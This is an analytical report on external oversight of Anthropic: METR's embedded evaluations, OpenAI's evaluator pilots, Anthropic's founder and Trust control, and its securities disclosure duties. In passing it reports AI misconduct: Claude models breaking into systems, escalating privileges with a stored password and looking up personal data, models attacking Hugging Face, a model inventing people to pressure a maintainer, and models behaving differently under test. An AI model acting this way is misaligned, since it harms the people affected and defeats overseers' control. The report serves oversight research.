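Even so, readers lose a lot when they see only the verdict and not the evidence. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. An auditor compares a company's claims with a standard. In AI safety, Cotra writes, companies rarely make claims precise enough to check, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. She thinks the field can't develop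 such standards while it has to rely on judgments that outsiders can't examine. Cotra works at METR, so her criticism does not come from distrust of the evaluators, though she was writing for herself.

### What the arrangement has produced

METR published three reviews of Anthropic between October 15 and November 5. The first, on October 20, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings. The other two were the acceleration study and a review of what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its August Risk Report.

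The new access probably doesn't account for all of this. The acceleration study, which ended on October 29, was about four-fifths done when Anthropic announced the arrangement, and the October 20 review came out five days after the announcement. METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's reports since 2025. METR has not yet produced a study that it is known to have started under the October terms.

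METR's earlier work suggests that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed. In November, METR questioned Anthropic's judgment that its July models had not crossed the threshold for accelerated research. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced that disclosure, since Anthropic had to read the reviews to redact them, but the company had already warned that it might be close to it.

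**The summer's incidents.** As of August, METR planned to review Claude's break-ins, but its list of updates through November 5 doesn't include a review. METR may have published one anyway, because the list also omits its investigation of how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which appears on its home page. Still, Anthropic's own account of what Claude did, and why, appears to be the fullest one available to the public.

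**The waiting period.** Nothing public indicates that METR checks whether Anthropic keeps its 14-day wait, and all of METR's published work on Anthropic predates the rule. Such checks would fit the role Amodei described in September, when he called embedded evaluators the key step for making "any pacing commitments" verifiable.

METR could easily compare the date when a model finished training with the records of which teams used it in the next two weeks, but judging the purpose of each use would be much harder. Anthropic could also redact the dates and the records, since both are non-public. METR might then be able to tell the public that the company had broken the rule but not how.

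### Anthropic's other evaluators

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. In October it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. As of that month's announcement, Anthropic reported giving employee-like access only to METR.

The Accenture partnership involves the most money. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic calls the partnership a step toward embedding evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

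Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits these criteria awkwardly, regardless of exactly who pays whom, because it makes part of its money by helping businesses adopt AI and is building a new line of work with the company it will assess. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

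### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Anthropic likens the METR team to resident bank examiners, and Amodei had already pointed to bank supervisors who work alongside employees. The comparison fits their daily work, because both work inside the institution for long periods and can see decisions being made, whereas a visitor would get a finished report.

METR works under an agreement with Anthropic, while US bank examiners act for agencies with powers set out in statute. A bank has to open its books to examiners and answer their questions, and it can't dismiss them for being difficult. If they find an unsafe practice, the agency can order the bank to correct it, fine the bank, or remove the people responsible. If an Anthropic employee declines to answer METR's questions, METR can note that in its report, and if it finds a monitor that doesn't work, it can recommend a better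 one.

METR can tell the public what it finds, whereas bank examination reports are generally confidential, so the public may never learn what an examiner found. However, bank examiners can force a bank to change, and METR has no equivalent power. It would need legal powers to be fully comparable to a bank examiner. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that the law require embedded evaluators.

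### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's September pledge by promising employee-level access too. On November 16, three days before Anthropic's listing, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes these arrangements as apparently much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

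| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | "Ongoing", with no public end date | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can prove it independently | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

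The ban on publishing about internal-only models is the most serious of these limits. A company may use its strongest models in its own research for months before releasing them, if it ever does. Under Transluce's terms, METR could not have published the part of its acceleration study that relied on such models.

OpenAI's rule about employees could also keep a lot of information from the public. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), if OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off since spring, the remark itself might never be published. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, but it can ask evaluators to delay publication.

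METR's assignment at OpenAI is narrower than its role at Anthropic but promising. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehavior that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

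OpenAI's terms include a protection that Anthropic could usefully copy, if it doesn't already have something similar. Transluce will give its unredacted findings, including what the public can't see, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above management. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

The terms are also better than OpenAI's earlier ones. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's (2026) post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, though he thinks the pilot falls well short of Altman's pledge.

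### Does it help to be inside?

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on things a test of the model can't measure, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognizes a test.

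Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but METR's experience at Anthropic supports the conclusion too. METR made two findings there that nobody could have made from outside. It learned from the private version of the August Risk Report that Anthropic was less sure about its speed than the public version suggested. In March, it also reported new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, which a METR staff member had found by attacking the monitoring from inside.

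Outside tests are still useful. In a test run by the British government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer, which hadn't happened in any of Anthropic's four known incidents. Outside tests can also be easier for others to repeat. No other team can currently repeat METR's acceleration study, because the data is Anthropic's. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

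SE Gyges (2026) is the harshest critic of the arrangement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The evidence for closeness comes from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

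METR has told the public that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence and had plausibly crossed its own threshold. This is some evidence of METR's independence, since an evaluator that had lost it would be unlikely to say either. But social ties can have subtler effects, such as influencing which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and published disagreements wouldn't reveal those. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may help with the same problem there.

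Gyges wrote about staffing a month before Anthropic announced that the team had six members. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but they can't monitor a company that had to scan about 481 million transcripts for one type of incident. They will have to choose where to look, and AI will do much of the searching.

The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. METR can publish a criticism or leave in protest, but if it left, it would lose the access that made its criticism informative.

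## Who inside Anthropic can enforce or drop these measures?

METR can criticize Anthropic, but only Anthropic's managers, its directors and those who elect the directors can make it act. When Amodei published his November essay, management could probably have dropped the waiting period on its own. The board could order management to keep it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of the board, could replace the directors it elected if they refused to give that order. Public shareholders have none of these powers.

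### The five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. The table is based on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed two days before trading began.

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | Matters put to shareholders generally, at one vote per share | Yes |
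| N | Strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | Matters put to shareholders generally, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

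*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names Amazon and Google among the holders of Class N shares. Both companies have billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, but their Class N shares carry no ordinary vote.

The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total votes, because its number of votes rises with everyone else's. If all the Class A shares together have *V* votes, the Class F share has *V* × 50.1/49.9, or about 1.004*V*. With ten billion Class A votes, it would have about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then sold another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 11.04 billion, so selling stock never dilutes the founders' majority.

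The founders' voting power is somewhat higher than 50.1%, because they also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg puts these at about 240 million each, or nearly 1.7 billion for all seven. He also says that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The founders therefore owned about a tenth of Anthropic when it filed in October. Their Class A shares should add about five percentage points to their 50.1%, or more if much of the stock is nonvoting Class N. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under proxies the charities can't revoke, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

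The founders have had this majority only since the listing. Anthropic planned to issue the Class F share immediately before completing the offering, and it announced the completion on November 20, ten days before Amodei's essay.

### How seven founders cast one vote

The seven founders are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. None of them controls the Class F share alone. If a majority of the continuing founders can't agree on a vote, the share's votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

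Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic keep the waiting period for at least two years. Three founders vote for the proposal, three vote against it and one abstains. The Class A votes split 60 to 40 in favor, so the Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes. If four founders had agreed to vote against it, it would have failed even with every other shareholder in favor. Outside investors can therefore decide a matter only when the founders are deadlocked.

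The founders' share keeps its 50.1% of the vote as founders leave, until Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. Controlling that vote takes four members while all seven remain, but only two if three remain. If Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, were two of the last three, they could together outvote all the public shareholders.

Under Anthropic's plans for the time after Class F, the board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An investor who bought up Class A shares could still win only the minority of seats that the Trust doesn't fill, and would have to wait for them to come up for election. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic while they hold the Class F share, and that the Trust will run it once enough of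 them have left.

### What the Trust can do

Anthropic created the Trust because it thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough. That status allows directors to weigh the public's interests against profit, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that it leaves them accountable only to shareholders. The Trust is supposed to change this by choosing most of the directors.

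In October, before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), used the company's charter to work out who had elected each director. The Trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats. It had filled three, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Holders of common stock had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. Now that the company is listed, the founders' share normally decides the election for every seat the Trust doesn't fill.

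The trustees can't order Anthropic to stop a training run or hold back a release. Popular AI notes that in the S-1 Anthropic denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can give advice, and they can remove and replace the directors they elected. If those directors have a majority, they can give that order, because the board supervises management and can dismiss the chief executive.

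Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, credits the Trust with a stronger power, the ability to block important decisions. The charter that loops read does give the Trust a veto over converting its special share into ordinary stock, but that veto protects the Trust's own position and doesn't cover training or releasing models.

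The charter also entitled the Trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. loops presumes that the notice is meant to give the Trust time to act through its directors. The notice is useful against a sale of the company or its best model. Dropping a safety measure is neither, so management might not have to tell the trustees about it.

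The trustees would also need to understand what they were told. Anthropic (2026) describes the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", and none of its trustees holds equity in the company. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty as of late October.

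Mowshowitz calls this a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair. Bernanke knows a lot about institutions under stress, and Fontaine and Stubbs know about national security. None of the four built a career in AI safety, so they would probably have to rely on others to judge whether a 14-day wait makes a difference.

The Trust has a regular chance to address the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trustees, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. A trustee who disliked a decision could say so there, though possibly many months later.

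### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz also concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Class F share doesn't count in elections for the Trust's seats, so the founders can't use it to overrule the Trust in an ordinary vote. They would have to change or abolish the Trust.

Nothing in the October charter let other shareholders override the Trust, and loops inferred that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the mechanism as it was then. The trustees could amend the arrangement together with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the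 trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe".

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, cites this last route as a reason to doubt the whole arrangement. If stockholders can abolish the Trust when they are unhappy enough with it, the trustees can do only what stockholders will tolerate. The post also notes that the trust agreement could be enforced by the company or by stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, and that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do something stockholders didn't like.

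Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its S-1 on October 26, which partly answered the complaint about secrecy. If the supermajority rule survived the listing and the Class F votes count toward it, the balance of power has changed a lot since 2023. The founders start with just over half of the votes, so they are closer to a supermajority than outside investors, who can't abolish the Trust without them.

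How many more votes the founders would need depends on the threshold. At two thirds, for example, they would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the Class A votes. Their own shares would supply roughly a tenth of the Class A votes, so they would need nearly a quarter from other holders. At 85%, they would need about 70% of the Class A votes, including their own, which would be much harder to get.

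The employees could matter here through Class E. Anthropic limits that class to "certain limited matters" on the cover of its S-1, and Popular AI describes these as specified protections. If they include changing the Trust, Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can overrule it together, and the founders could not do so without the employees. His reading is plausible, but it concerns a constitutional change, and the founders would hardly attempt one to win an argument over a single model.

 

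The employees might not simply follow the founders. Those who doubt that Anthropic can safely release its strongest models might well prefer a stronger Trust. But they work for managers whom the founders lead. Rijo also reports that employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock, so a researcher who quits in protest and joins another laboratory gives up the vote.

### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

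Most safety decisions never reach a shareholder vote. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, made the main decisions. They decided whether a model's test results and safeguards were good enough to go ahead, and shared their decision with the board and the Trust.

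The same two people proposed changes to the policy. The board had to approve each change and consult the Trust about it, but it did not need the Trust's consent, so it could approve a change over the trustees' objections. Anthropic had to publish the new version before it took effect.

Anthropic has revised the policy since then, most recently in July 2026, so some of these roles may have changed. If the earlier roles also apply to Risk Reports, Amodei and the scaling officer approve them. Kaplan, a co-founder, replaced McCandlish, also a co-founder, as scaling officer in October 2024. The two people who judge whether a model is safe enough would then also be among the seven who share the Class F vote.

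METR's reviews of the August Risk Report came from outside this group, but Anthropic didn't need METR's approval.

### A test case: dropping the waiting period in March 2027

Suppose that in March 2027 a competitor releases a much better model, and Anthropic's management decides that 14 days is now too long to keep its researchers away from a new model. By then, the 14-day rule might not yet have applied to any model.

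Unless Anthropic has written the rule into the RSP by then, the procedure for changing the RSP won't protect it. Amodei introduced the rule in an essay, as an experiment. The right-hand column below assumes the 2025 procedure still applies.

| | The wait is still an experiment | The wait is part of the RSP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must agree | Apparently only management | The board, after the chief executive and the scaling officer propose the change |
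| Who must hear of it | Nobody that Anthropic has named | The Trust, which the board must consult |
| What the public learns | Whatever Anthropic or METR publishes | The new wording, before it takes effect |

State laws on published safety frameworks and the disclosure duties of a listed company could add to either column.

An objection would most naturally start in the board's safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the Trust. To overrule management, they would need a majority of the full board.

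With the seat that Kreps left still empty, there would be six directors, and Razavi, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan could outvote the Amodeis by four to two. If one of the four sided with the Amodeis, the vote would be tied, and under the October charter Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would therefore need only one ally besides his sister. The Trust could strengthen its position considerably by filling the empty seat, because he would then need two. However, loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again for the listing, and the tie-break may not have survived.

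The Trust could replace the directors it had elected if they sided with management. It couldn't remove either of the Amodeis from the board, but a new majority could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. A fight over control of the board would be far out of proportion to a two-week delay. Replacing directors is the Trust's strongest power, and it is better suited to a major breach than to a measure that Anthropic drops quietly because a competitor is catching up.

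Others could object to the change but not prevent it. Public shareholders could propose a resolution, but four founders could defeat it. Employees could complain internally, tell METR or resign. METR could report that researchers had started using a model early, though perhaps without the evidence. If none of them spoke up, the public might learn of the change only when somebody asked why Anthropic had started using a new model so soon.

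Management could end the other November measures even more easily, because it has apparently published no criteria for starting the January training run or resuming releases. It could do either without openly breaking a rule.

### Two views of founder control

Founder control protects safety measures that cost money. An investor who thinks the six-week training delay is a waste can sell the shares, but can't vote out the people who ordered it. Anthropic argues in the S-1 that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and Popular AI grants that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns. Founder control would matter more if Anthropic alone adopted a 60- or 90-day wait, since that would cost much more than the measures it has taken so far.

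The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price but doesn't remove the incentive. At the offering price of $83, 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, so each founder would keep about $4 billion.

The argument against founder control is that it equally protects founders who abandon a safety measure. Investors who bought shares because of Anthropic's safety promises would have no extra influence. Anthropic warns in the S-1 that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The founders' votes also don't depend on how much stock they keep. According to Lichtenberg, they could give away 98% of their shares and still take part in the controlling vote.

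Anthropic's seven founders may also share blind spots. The company has admitted misjudging how fast its research was accelerating, and the founders might all make that kind of mistake at once. The independent directors and the trustees are there partly to catch such mistakes. But Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on the board's nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that this is possible because Nasdaq exempts companies under this kind of control from its usual independence rule.

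Founder control is fairly common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's Trust is unusual because it gives people with no financial stake a way to remove most of the board. Whether that makes the company safer depends on the trustees, who have not yet publicly disagreed with the founders.

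Investors can also press Anthropic without voting. According to Rijo, the contracts filed with the S-1 allow Google to tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted. If a long pause in releases caused Anthropic to miss those targets, it could lose money it needs for computing power, and the founders' 50.1% would not prevent that.

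## What must Anthropic do as a listed company?

Neither US securities law nor Delaware company law requires Anthropic to wait 14 days, postpone a training run or hold back a release. These laws mostly govern what the company tells investors about such decisions. Five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month in training a frontier model, though this may not have been the delay he announced.

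The deadlines and definitions here are those in force in 2025. That year, SEC chair Paul Atkins said he wanted to lighten the rules for newly listed companies, so some may have changed since.

### What the officers certify and the auditor checks

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that to their knowledge it contains no material misstatement, and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls. At Anthropic, Amodei and Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, will sign. The prospectus already covered the third quarter, so the first report they certify should be the annual report for 2026, due by March 31, 2027.

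Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year (section 404(a)). At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give its own opinion on those controls (section 404(b)). The SEC lets a newly listed company leave both the assessment and the opinion out of its first annual report.

On the cover of the November 17 amendment, Anthropic ticked the box for a "non-accelerated filer", a category that is exempt from the auditor's opinion. Newly listed companies start in this category, whatever their size, because they have not yet been reporting for a year. Anthropic did not tick the box for an "emerging growth company", a status that lets companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion postpone the auditor's opinion for up to five years. Its 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan,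 2026). Both the assessment and the auditor's opinion should therefore come with the annual report for 2027, due by February 29, 2028.

If the shorter forecasts of automation are right, Claude could be doing most of Anthropic's research before an auditor gives its first opinion on the company's financial controls, such as who approves invoices.

The auditor's opinion will cover only the reliability of the accounts. Rijo reports that Anthropic's stated commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two filings a week apart. For that figure, an auditor would test whether someone independent of the negotiators checks that the total includes every signed contract, but would have no reason to test whether a monitor detects an AI agent switching off its own logs.

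The SEC's definition of financial controls might not cover even the theft of a model. It includes unauthorized use of a company's assets, but only where this could materially affect the financial statements. Under US accounting rules, companies generally count research as an expense when they do it, so the weights of a model developed in-house are largely absent from the balance sheet, and a thief could copy them without changing any of its figures.

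The SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had broken into, partly under a related provision on internal accounting controls. In 2024 a federal judge in New York held that the provision concerns financial accounting and doesn't cover cybersecurity in general. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

The one real overlap is billing. If Claude changes the program that measures customer usage, the auditor will want to know who approved the change. A satisfactory answer would give assurance about the revenue figure, but not about what the same model does on a research cluster.

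### How an incident would reach investors

Disclosure controls get no year of grace. Anthropic needs them working from the first annual report.

A report of an AI incident could take many steps to reach Amodei and Rao. A monitor might flag an agent's behavior, an engineer would confirm that the alarm is real, and a manager in security or safety would pass it to a disclosure committee of lawyers and finance staff, who would judge whether it matters to investors. The SEC has recommended such committees since 2002.

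Disclosure controls can fail when information known to staff doesn't reach executives, as happened at First American Financial, a title insurer. In 2019 a journalist told the company that its website was exposing more than 800 million document images. Executives issued public statements without knowing that the company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier and not fixed it. The SEC charged the company with inadequate disclosure controls, which didn't require showing that the executives had lied, and First American paid a penalty of about $488,000.

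Anthropic has had failures at the early steps. Human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the January break-in by a Claude model went unnoticed for about seven months. A similar delay today could last through two certified reports, and both officers could sign them honestly because they wouldn't know about the problem. The SEC might still ask whether the procedures they relied on were adequate.

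A training delay has a much shorter route, because management decides on it. The difficulty there is judging whether investors need to know.

Employees can also bypass the procedures. Sarbanes-Oxley protects staff of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud or violations of SEC rules. It does not cover purely technical complaints, so an engineer who reports that some agents run unmonitored is protected only if she reasonably believes that the company is committing such fraud or violations, for example by misleading shareholders about its monitoring.

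### Liability for the prospectus and for later statements

The strictest rule is section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. If a registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or omitted a material fact that it needed, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't. The accuracy of Anthropic's statement is judged as of its effective date, November 18.

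Section 11 limits damages to losses measured from the offering price, which was $83. An investor who paid $111 on the first morning and sold at $98 lost money but has no damages under this section, because $98 is above the offering price. If the shares fell to $73 because of something the prospectus had concealed, damages could reach $10 a share, or about $11.3 billion across the 1.127 billion shares Anthropic counted when the offering closed. The real total would be lower, partly because buyers must trace their shares to the offering.

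Shareholders who sue over statements made after the listing mostly rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5. They have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that it caused their loss. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that saying nothing about a subject doesn't violate the rule's ban on misleading statements, although a half-truth can.

A risk warning can also be a half-truth if it describes something as possible when it has already happened. Federal appeals judges in California have allowed suits over such warnings. Anthropic seems to have written its October filing with this in mind. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's statement that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI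 training* (2026) reports that the filing also described the summer's break-ins, including one in which an early version of a model used a stored password to gain administrator privileges and looked up an individual's personal data. These disclosures make it harder for investors to argue later that they weren't warned.

### Did the prospectus disclose the training delay?

Radar Digital mainly covers a different passage, in which Anthropic told investors on October 26 that it had delayed pre-training a frontier model by more than a month to better protect the weights from theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the same prospectus passage on the first day of trading. Both are minor outlets, but they include different surrounding details, so they probably didn't copy each other.

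This might be the delay in the essay. The purpose matches, and "more than a month" is consistent with "at least six weeks". But Anthropic described it in the past tense, and the run that Amodei discusses wasn't due until November, so it could equally be an earlier delay that had already ended. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic did not identify the model or the dates. The October passage, as reported, also covers only security and intellectual property, whereas Amodei gave alignment as a second reason.

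If the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay, Anthropic knew about it before the listing and disclosed it in general terms. The essay then added the January date, the alignment work and the possibility of an extension. A complaint about the prospectus would have to be based on those details.

If they are different, the date of the second decision matters, because a decision after November 18 could not have been in the prospectus. If Anthropic made it earlier, the question is whether buyers would have cared about another delay when they already knew about one and had read a warning that safety measures may slow the company down. The Straits Times and the other press accounts don't give the date or allege that Anthropic broke a disclosure rule.

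Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, given everything else that is public. For an uncertain event, materiality depends on both how likely the event is and how large it would be.

The best argument that the delay is material comes from Amodei, who called it "very substantial" in a race where the leaders are months apart. Against this, Rojas notes that the delay doesn't affect the availability of current models, so it doesn't reduce present sales. And Amodei had already told the public in September that he wanted to slow capabilities down.

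If the next model brought in an extra $2 billion a quarter (an invented figure), a six-week delay would push back roughly $900 million of revenue, or a little over 5% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Accountants often start from 5% when they judge materiality, but the SEC warned in 1999 against relying on it. The delay looks borderline. The pause in general releases may matter sooner, because it concerns models that are closer to sale. If it noticeably affects revenue, Anthropic will have to discuss it in its annual report, where management must describe known trends.

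**Did Anthropic need to file a Form 8-K?** A listed company files a Form 8-K to report certain events between its regular reports, usually within four business days. The SEC's list of these events includes the departure of a director and the purchase of a large business, but not a late product or training run. Anthropic could have filed a Form 8-K voluntarily, but the press accounts don't mention one.

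US law has no general rule requiring companies to publish material news immediately. Nasdaq asks listed companies to disclose material information promptly, but lets them wait when early disclosure would harm the company and the news can be kept confidential. Nasdaq enforces this rule itself, and courts have generally not let shareholders sue over violations. Dealers must also make the prospectus available to buyers for 25 days after a listed offering begins, a period that included November 30, so Anthropic had a reason to keep it current during that time.

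### What protects a promise about the future

In 1995, Congress gave companies some protection from shareholder suits over their forecasts. Shareholders generally can't win a suit over a forward-looking statement if the company labeled it as one and gave specific reasons it might not come true, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The protection doesn't apply to SEC enforcement or to statements made in connection with an IPO.

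The October filing and its amendments fall within that exclusion. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research, and that it didn't plan to let Claude build frontier models without effective oversight. Those statements had only the older protection developed by judges, under which clear warnings can make a forecast immaterial. This probably explains some of the filing's caution. Mowshowitz read it as Anthropic downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, but a promise to slow down would have been awkward in a document that carries strict liability.

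The essay was published after Anthropic had become a reporting company and ten days after the offering closed, so it is probably outside the exclusion. A plaintiff could argue that it was still connected with the IPO because it fell within the 25 days, but that argument is weak for a personal essay on policy.

The protection doesn't cover the essay's claims about the past, such as that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 issues and that no incident caused the delay. It can cover the 14-day wait, which is a plan. Amodei's description of the wait as an experiment, which Häggström quotes, also makes it hard to argue later that he guaranteed anything. Anthropic could drop the wait without having misled anybody, provided that it meant to follow it when Amodei announced it. It would be in more trouble if it quietly dropped the wait and kept telling investors that it was in force.

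It makes little difference that Amodei published the essay on his own website. In 2018 the SEC sued Elon Musk over posts on his personal Twitter account about taking Tesla private, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle.

### Who heard first, and what the shares did

Under the SEC's Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), a listed company that deliberately gives material news to analysts, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it must tell the public at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must publish the news promptly, usually within 24 hours. The rule doesn't apply to news shared with journalists or with people who have agreed to keep it confidential. METR can therefore see unpublished plans without triggering the rule, as long as its agreement with Anthropic requires it to keep them confidential.

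The best-known case about executives' own web pages involved Reed Hastings, who is one of Anthropic's directors. In 2012, when he was chief executive of Netflix, he wrote on Facebook that its members had watched a billion hours in a month, which Netflix had not announced in a press release. The SEC investigated, brought no charges, and concluded in 2013 that a company can use such channels if it has told investors in advance where to look. By that standard, material news can safely appear on Amodei's site only if Anthropic has told investors to look there. But there has been no report that any investor saw the essay early, and the news spread fast. Lotz covered it in an article timed at 9:07 a.m. in New York, 23 minutes before regular trading began.

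The shares had dipped below $83 in the week before November 30 and stood at about $98.85 early that day. More than half of that recovery came before the essay. Officers of listed companies must report their own trades, and *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (Rao, 2026) lists prices of $90.00 to $92.24 for November 27, the last trading day before the essay. The early price on November 30 was only slightly above the first day's close of just over $97.

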